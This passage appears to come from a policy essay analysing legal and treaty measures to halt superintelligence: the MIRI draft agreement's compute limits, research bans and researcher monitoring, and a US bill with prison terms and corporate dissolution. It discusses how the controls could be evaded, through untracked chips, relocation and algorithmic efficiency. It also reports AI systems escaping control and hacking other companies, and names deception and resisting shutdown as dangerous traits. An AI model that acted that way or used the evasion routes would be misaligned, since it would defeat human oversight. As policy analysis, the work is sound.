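At least one American doctor got around the clause. In 2016 John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, helped a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. His team prepared the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The couple had a healthy boy. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique, but it did not prosecute him. He was also the doctor who discussed medical tourism with He Jiankui in 2018.

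Companies have since taken up the idea of heritable editing. The best funded is Preventive, a San Francisco start-up that wants to prevent inherited disease. Business Standard (2025) reports that it has raised about $30 million and has looked at places such as the United Arab Emirates because of American restrictions. According to The Independent, Preventive's investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. Katherine Long, a journalist who investigated the company, told the Californian broadcaster KQED that its founder, Lucas Harrington, thinks embryo editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. Two other American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, announced similar ambitions in 2025.

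A rule in the Emirates, quoted by Baylis and colleagues, forbids fertility centres to make "non-therapeutic" genetic changes to eggs. It seems to leave room for preventing disease, but not for all embryo editing, which news reports often describe as legal there. The survey counts the country among the five that prohibit heritable editing with exceptions. A company looking for a host country needs only one such exception, however many other countries have bans.

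A rule applying a country's criminal law to its nationals abroad, like the one in the chemical weapons treaty, would make this kind of move much riskier for scientists. The United States could not currently apply such a rule to embryo editing, because US law does not make it a specific crime. AI companies would find it harder to move than these scientists, since they need thousands of advanced chips as well as a few experts, but they also have far more money.

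Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. If it then starts a pregnancy in the Emirates, American prosecutors may have no charge to bring.

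## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence: research bans, monitoring and penalties

Preventive can look for a host country because no treaty obliges every state to ban heritable editing. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to stop AI developers from moving to a country that allows their work. It would oblige each member to ban large training runs and research that lets smaller runs produce equally capable models. No other published proposal explains how to control private AI researchers in as much detail.

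The draft's fifteen articles contain a great deal about detecting forbidden work and very little about punishing it. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that limits on training would not last long without it.

### What each state would have to forbid

Under Article I, a member may not develop superintelligence and must prohibit and prevent anyone else from doing so within its borders and jurisdiction. Members also may not permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would be the last safe one. The draft does not define AGI, but a company trying to build one would almost certainly be doing something that Article I covers.

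Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could safely test a system against that definition, so Scher and colleagues have members presume that any developer exceeding the agreed compute limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. A company's good intentions would then be no defence. But a criminal court might refuse to presume what a defendant intended, so a national statute would do better to make exceeding the limit an offence in itself.

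Article VIII(3)(b) imposes a similar duty for research. Each member "prohibits and prevents prohibited research by any entity within its jurisdiction", which would include companies and universities. The word "prevents" makes this look like an obligation of result, which a member could breach even with strict laws and diligent inspections.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute it needs
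- ways of training a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or of getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions on chip research are mainly meant to protect the monitoring system. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide. A new manufacturing method might let someone make chips outside the supply chain that governments watch.

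The draft would have an agency called the Coalition Technical Body sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring. Because the agency would decide what belongs in each class, a scientist could not tell from the treaty alone which experiments were illegal. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

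Members must also not assist prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. They want each of the three countries to stop the part that happens on its territory.

The paragraph on assistance needs redrafting because it binds only the member states. A final treaty should also require members to stop private people from assisting. It should copy the chemical weapons treaty's rule on nationals abroad, which Article VIII lacks. In the United States, a ban on teaching and publishing would face the First Amendment objections that Mark and Scher described in 2025.

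### The limits on training

The draft regulates training by the number of operations and by the size of the group of chips. It measures chips against the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Giving an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
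| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

Under these limits, a developer could not lawfully repeat the training runs for two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could still run the models they already had, so the public could keep using today's AI services. The agency could also authorise larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

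A company planning a training run between the two main limits would have to hand over its code and give the agency supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and they would allow only methods on an approved list. These checks would also help enforce the research ban, because someone who had secretly invented a better algorithm could not use it in a large monitored run without revealing it.

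Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At a realistic half of their maximum speed, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the limit on chips to make a forbidden run impractically slow. But the same 16 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and could reach 25 times that in a year. Failing to report the run would be illegal, but no inspector would be watching the chips. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement would rely on informers and fear of the penalty.

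### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms would quickly weaken the limits on compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

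They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and governments might get little warning of it.

Newer research suggests that the estimate of a threefold yearly gain is too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then estimated the effect of extra compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differed in size but shared a training recipe. On this scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points. The best models were gaining a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Better algorithms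 and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

If that is right, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²² limit in about two and a half years. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a full range from no improvement to a factor of 50. The two oldest generations of Llama gave factors of five and four, and the newest gave 20. Chips are also getting cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Even with the older threefold figure for algorithms, the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall by a factor of about four a year.

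In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and said Anthropic now favours 10²⁵.

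On the online forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the figures really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Both have a point. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a hundred times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within that limit by about the middle of 2029.

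The lowest limit may last longer than these calculations suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 10% more efficient. Gains measured on the best models may therefore overstate the gains available to someone with 16 chips.

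Even so, an agreement that limited training but not research would need constant revision. Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) accept this in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Their draft treaty has the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and does not restrict research. Members would instead meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall as algorithms improved. Developers would also have to follow safety rules for any system above 10²¹ FLOP.

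The 2023 draft explicitly bans AGI by requiring each state to prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing or using AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. It also bans possessing or using any system above the upper limit. That would have shut down GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, whereas the MIRI draft would leave existing models running. Like the MIRI draft, the 2023 draft specifies no penalties, and requires only "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty.

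Miotti and Wasil's draft would leave scientists free to improve algorithms, but the public would lose its best AI models, and the limit on new ones would keep falling. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep the models they have but would make some research illegal. If algorithms are improving as quickly as the newer estimates suggest, any halt meant to last decades seems to need a research ban.

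### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX requires each member to set up a domestic agency, or give an existing one new powers, to enforce the research ban. The agency would stay in touch with people working in neighbouring fields and tell them what the ban covers. It would also penalise violations and run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

Accidental discoveries are likely, because someone improving a medical model could easily find a method that also works for general-purpose AI. The agency would want to hear about it before the person told colleagues. But Article IX contains no promise of immunity from prosecution for those who report a discovery, so many researchers would probably keep quiet.

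Other governments would need evidence that each state was enforcing the ban. Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials could gather it by interviewing people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in related areas, and by monitoring where these people were employed. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including companies that used to do AI research.

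An earlier version went further. *Article IX*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts" and has a new international agency conduct the interviews and audits. The later draft drops "whereabouts", which makes the monitoring less intrusive, but officials might take longer to notice that an expert had moved to an uncooperative country.

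Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier AI development depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the people credited on six major models, 2,708 in total, and roughly doubled that number to cover companies such as Anthropic that do not publish such lists. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to building frontier models. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant budget to build them.

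About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Fewer than 300 officials, each doing one interview every working day, could interview all of them in a year. That is a small number of officials for two large governments, but a person doing forbidden research could lie. Wider groups would be too large to interview. The main chip companies employ around a million people, and between several million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

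All these estimates assume that people do the research. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the work on algorithms. If a handful of people can direct thousands of AI systems doing research, officials could interview every known expert and still miss the most important project. They would learn more by monitoring the chips those systems run on.

The draft also provides for rewards, modelled on the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues suggest similar help for AI researchers who lose their jobs under the agreement. AI researchers earn far more than Soviet physicists did, but the agreement would close the projects that now compete to hire them. Governments could therefore offer less than today's salaries and still keep most researchers in legal work.

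Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a secret project. Under Article X, members would offer asylum to informers and their families, ban retaliation, and treat as void any confidentiality agreement that would block a report. The drafters also considered cash rewards, but noted that governments might see these as paying citizens to betray their country.

### Penalties for people and for states

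Penalties under Article IX must be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and act as a "sufficient deterrent". Each member must pass whatever laws this requires. Neither the article nor its commentary specifies a prison term or a fine. The commentary says that penalties may need to be severe, and cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the law of treason as precedents.

The requirements that penalties be proportionate and that they deter can conflict. A student who tests a forbidden algorithm on a laptop has done little measurable harm, so a proportionate penalty might be light. But the algorithm could help someone build superintelligence, and a light penalty might not deter the next student. A member could set a maximum sentence of one year in prison and insist that this was enough, and the other members would have no agreed figure to hold it to. Researchers would then have a reason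 to move there. The agreement could reduce this problem by specifying the lowest maximum sentence that a member may adopt.

In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The International Criminal Court could then try the researcher if their own government would not, though neither the United States nor China has joined the court. The present definition requires an attack on a civilian population, so the court's members would have to amend it. The proposed wording would also miss the most likely offender, who believes that superintelligence will benefit everyone.

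The draft is much more specific about states that break the rules. A member facing a complaint would have to respond within days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article XII would also let members use targeted cyber or military attacks against facilities developing superintelligence, in an emergency or once other methods had failed. A state would have to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

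Under the draft, a government that sheltered a forbidden project would risk an attack, but it would still decide how to sentence the people running the project. The threat might still affect those people, because a state that feared sanctions or bombing would have a strong reason to prosecute its own researchers. This is probably the draft's best way to deal with a government that treats its AI companies as national assets, though it would work much better on small countries than on the United States or China.

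### Surveillance, vague rules and secret projects

Critics can fairly object that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, because officials would track scientists and control large computing centres. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications.

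This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will see a definite loss of privacy to guard against a speculative danger. The drafters propose narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, but Article IX includes few of them. A researcher's home state may supervise the interviews, and officials must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The article gives researchers no right to refuse an interview or bring a lawyer. Democratic legislatures could add such rights in their own laws, but scientists in China would have less protection.

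The vague categories of restricted research are harder to defend. A court would have to decide whether a method would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities towards superintelligence, perhaps before anyone had tried it on a large model. Scher and colleagues concede that broad categories of research are difficult to prohibit when so many people in private companies already have the relevant knowledge. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

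The draft agreement would let researchers ask a division of the Coalition Technical Body where the boundaries of the research ban lie. The division would include a representative from every member and revise the boundaries as the science changed. This would help a cautious company that had time to wait for an answer. But in an emergency, the head of the agency could also change the boundaries immediately, for up to thirty days, so an experiment could become illegal from one day to the next. National laws should therefore punish only people who had fair notice of a change, and reserve long prison terms for those who knew the work was prohibited.

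Governments might also break the agreement themselves. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret project, because it would need many researchers and chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice a small team using ordinary computers to work on a new kind of AI. A member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision.

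The Council decides by consensus, however, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members and can approve an inspection by majority vote. That would be much better at exposing an American or Chinese project, but neither country is likely to join a body that could outvote it on inspections. The later draft relies instead on the two rivals spying on each other, which they already do.

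### What would make control infeasible later

The drafters acknowledged that neither government was ready to sign such an agreement in 2025. They published it partly so that a text would exist if opinion changed after a crisis. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI by then. The paper identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and sorts them by whether they are reversible. Barnett co-wrote the 2025 draft, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it.

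| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less compute; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips; a more dispersed chip industry; training on scattered chips; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
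| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement between states |

The biggest change would come when someone trained a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could speed up AI research enough to produce a catastrophic successor, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would then have to control small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no state can yet prove to a rival that it has destroyed every copy. The weights of the best openly available models take up only about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

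The research ban could fail in other ways. Experts might move to countries that refused to cooperate. A government might keep classified AI programmes closed to inspectors, and even a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove that it had none. If AI systems could do the research themselves, rules aimed at human scientists would matter much less. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

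Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could start by locating existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and requiring new chips to report their location. They could also protect whistleblowers, and the United States and China could exchange information about their largest data centres. None of these measures would stop companies from developing AI, and most would also be useful for milder regulation.

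That advice is sensible, but the same uncertainty means that time may already be running out faster than Barnett hoped, judging by Anthropic's figures. A legislature can raise a prison term within weeks if it is frightened enough, but it cannot make people forget an algorithm they have already read, so penalties are among the easier things to change late.

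## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: prison and forced dissolution

The MIRI draft lets each government choose its own penalties. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the United States Congress, people who violate a ban on superintelligence would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face forced dissolution. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

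The prison term is not unusual for a serious federal crime. The definition of the crime is a bigger problem, because it seems to cover AI models that the leading companies already sell. Forced dissolution might not stop the work, since other companies could hire the dissolved company's staff and buy its chips.

### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause other advanced AI development. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, then in about 15 months a developer could stay below the threshold and still match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

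The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies, and the government has no similar supply of AI inspectors. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, so AI companies would have a strong interest in getting it staffed.

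After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department, advised by a board of outside experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown.

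The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though it could not rule out hidden copies. Removing a single capability is even less certain to work, because researchers have often restored abilities that developers had trained models to suppress.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors also want to use export controls and work with allies. Under the chemical weapons treaty, states accepted a duty before passing criminal laws, whereas Congress would create the crime before looking for partners. American diplomats could then ask other countries to match a law already in force, but American companies would have to stop before anyone knew whether China would do the same.

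### Which systems the ban covers

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This plainly included AGI. According to Stan, the bill they introduced three weeks later covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so that part of the definition would not cover an AGI that only matched people. The bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a test much like the one in the MIRI draft.

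A separate clause would extend the ban to AGI. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, which an AGI could do by definition because AI research is a cognitive task that people perform. Other traits include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

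Existing models probably qualify, because one trait is enough. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)).

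Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he seems to want people to keep using AI in medicine. But some of the traits are broad enough to cover simple software. A poker program that bluffs arguably deceives humans, and an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions arguably modifies its functions. An earlier Senate bill avoided this problem. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) counts a system as superintelligence only if it has, or could easily acquire, "all of the characteristics" on a list.

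Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about superintelligence, defends an imprecise definition. According to Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he says that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries experts must interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

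That is a good argument for giving a licensing agency some discretion, but it is weaker for a crime with a 20-year sentence, because the American constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges had to guess how risky a typical crime was. A judge applying the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would have even less guidance. Congress could reduce this vagueness by making the list of traits complete and having the department publish a test for each one.

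### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict an executive of Halden, the imaginary AI company, prosecutors would have to show that the executive had developed, possessed, funded or deployed a system with at least one of the traits. Using the system only inside the company would count as deployment, so Halden could not avoid liability by never releasing it. Prosecutors would not have to show that the system had hurt anyone.

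Prosecutors would also have to prove the executive's state of mind, and Reason reports that recklessness would be enough. In American criminal law, someone is usually reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This standard suits AGI research because developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A law that punished only those who knowingly or intentionally built a dangerous system would miss most of them.

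The best evidence against Halden would come from its own safety tests. Frontier developers already test whether their models can hack computers, help with weapons or automate research. If Halden's tests found one of these abilities, they would show that the company possessed an illegal system, and its managers could no longer claim ignorance if it kept the model. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Halden to test less. Congress should protect a company from prosecution if it promptly reports such a finding and hands control of the model to the department.

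The ban on possession could reach well beyond the companies. Some capable models are available for anyone to download, and a student with one on a university computer would possess it. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge the student, but they did charge Carol Anne Bond under a broadly worded chemical weapons law. The constitution forbids Congress to punish people for training a model before the law passed, but keeping the model afterwards could be a new offence. The law would therefore need a grace period for people to delete their copies or remove the banned traits.

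The ban would do less to stop research that produces only ideas. The forbidden acts all involve a system, so a mathematician who published a better training algorithm without building anything would apparently commit no crime. That avoids the worst conflict with the First Amendment. It also leaves people free to make small training runs more powerful, which the research ban in the MIRI draft was mainly meant to prevent.

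### Twenty years in prison

The sponsors say that a maximum of 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This is wrong for the main nuclear offence, because anyone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon faces at least 25 years and possibly life. The comparison fits better with a narrower federal crime, willingly taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, which carries up to 20 years. Both nuclear offences require more than recklessness, so the AI bill makes conviction easier, although its maximum sentence is lower than that for the main nuclear offence.

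The 20-year prison term is also only a maximum. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the term would apply "in some cases". According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties would also cover anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause, so prosecutors could act before a project succeeded. That matters more than a few extra years in prison, because the technology might be impossible to control once it exists.

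### Closing a company by force

In their September summary, Sanders and Casar also promised a "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, explains that this means forced dissolution, which cancels a company's charter and permanently ends its business.

American companies normally get their charters from a state. In Delaware, the legal home of many large companies, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke a charter for abuse of corporate powers. If the court agrees, the company stops ordinary business but continues to exist for at least three years to settle lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts. Shareholders receive whatever is left. Federal judges can already order a business to be dissolved under the main law against organised crime, but they must protect the rights of innocent people.

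The federal government could itself cancel the charters that the new department would issue. Similarly, since 1992, a national bank convicted of money laundering has faced a hearing on whether to cancel its charter. But regulators are reluctant to close a large bank. In 2024 TD Bank became the first American national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The bank and its parent company paid about $3 billion, and regulators limited the bank's growth, but it kept its charter.

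Courts have occasionally dissolved a major company. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company for joining a trust that controlled most American sugar refining. The trust then reorganised under a New Jersey charter and continued operating. New York's attorney general also tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association, accusing its leaders of misusing its money, but in 2022 a judge dismissed that part of the case because the alleged misconduct had not harmed the public in the way that dissolution requires.

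After the Second World War, the Allies broke up IG Farben, the German chemical giant whose scientists had discovered sarin. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst took over most of its West German business, and BASF and Bayer are still among the world's largest chemical companies. Although the Allies had complete control of Germany, they found it more useful to keep the factories running under new owners.

A conviction can destroy a company without any order to dissolve it, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2002 a jury found the firm guilty of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. It had to give up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its roughly 28,000 American employees left or lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not made clear enough to the jury that it could convict only if the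 firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. After the case, prosecutors became more willing to settle with large companies, and they would probably hesitate to seek the dissolution of an AI company over a disputed definition.

### Staff, models and chips

Dissolution would be even harder to use against a company with many other businesses. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but it also runs the world's most popular search engine and supplies the operating system for most smartphones. A court would be very unlikely to dissolve Alphabet because one laboratory trained an illegal model. If the law applied only to the legal entity that did the work, Alphabet could put its riskiest projects in a small subsidiary, and the government could dissolve only that subsidiary. The threat would be much greater for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI.

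If a court dissolved a company, its researchers would keep their skills and could then join a rival, because California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor. Prison or a professional ban would keep convicted researchers out of the field for a time, but most employees would probably face no charges.

Whoever winds up a company normally has to get a good price for its assets, and an AI company's most valuable assets include its models, training code and chips. Without special rules, the court could end up overseeing the sale of an almost finished AGI to the highest bidder. Supervised destruction would deal with models that the law prohibits, and it has some precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.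 But the code and experiment records might not count as a prohibited system, and a competitor could learn a great deal from them.

Congress could close most of these gaps by giving the department control of the company's AI assets, forbidding their sale to other frontier developers, and requiring the department to keep lawful services running while hospitals and other customers find replacements. That would make dissolution a better safeguard, though it would still punish many shareholders and employees who knew nothing about the crime.

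### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors' main argument is that AI companies are already losing control of their products. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. All three companies had earlier said they would pause or stop development if it outran their safeguards, and the sponsors complain that none has done so. Both points support outside regulation, and the second suggests that a regulator could not rely on voluntary promises, but they do not show that a permanent ban would work better than strict licensing.

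Miotti (2026), the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no technical solution in sight would let people control AI much smarter than they are. Miotti adds that even if one company found a solution, nothing would stop a competitor from going ahead without it. If Miotti is right about the science, a licence would be pointless, because no applicant could meet a reasonable safety standard.

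Some employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. In a statement that Fortune published, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, said that the most likely outcome on the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Most of their colleagues may not share these views, but employees who do might report a secret project, and a ban would depend heavily on such people.

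On the day of the announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, called the ban a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also argued that China would continue development despite the ban and gain a decisive lead, and that the underlying risks would remain.

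The strongest argument against an immediate American pause concerns China. Even Scher and colleagues, who support a ban, expected China to catch up within months if the United States stopped alone. Export controls might delay this, but the bill would start the pause before any agreement existed. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry opposed a mandatory pause for this reason, but said that no other industry sets its rules according to its own risk tolerance. His reply answers companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address those that would accept a pause if China paused too.

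Even some people who fear superintelligence would not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to make a deal that each side could verify.

### The bill's chances

The bill has made no visible progress since September in a Congress that Republicans control. It will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it. Sanders has struggled to win support for this kind of measure before. In March 2026 he proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action beyond its referral to a committee.

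Public opinion may help more this time. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders renewed his call for the ban in a Senate speech after the November midterm elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives also want potential Democratic presidential candidates to take up the ban.

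Trump is the larger obstacle, since he will be in office until January 2029. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he vetoed a ban, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

Casar is now considering a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican votes. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it, so he would first have to define it. If he reused the wording about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, the new bill would still cover today's leading models. If he banned only AI that improves itself without human help, companies could keep a few employees to approve each step and otherwise continue much as before.

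## Fines, licences and limits on pace: AI laws in force and the bills of late 2026

California may restrict self-improving AI before Congress does. On 7 December 2026, state legislators introduced one bill to limit the computing power that the largest AI companies spend on research and another to temporarily halt self-improving AI. The laws already in force in Europe, the United States and China are much milder. Depending on the place, developers must publish safety plans, test or register their models, or report accidents, and the usual penalty for not complying is a fine. None of the main laws prohibits companies from building AGI.

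Most of these duties also begin only when a company offers a model to the public, which leaves a large gap for unreleased models. The strongest American bills of late 2026 would close part of this gap by placing evaluators inside companies and limiting how fast those companies may advance.

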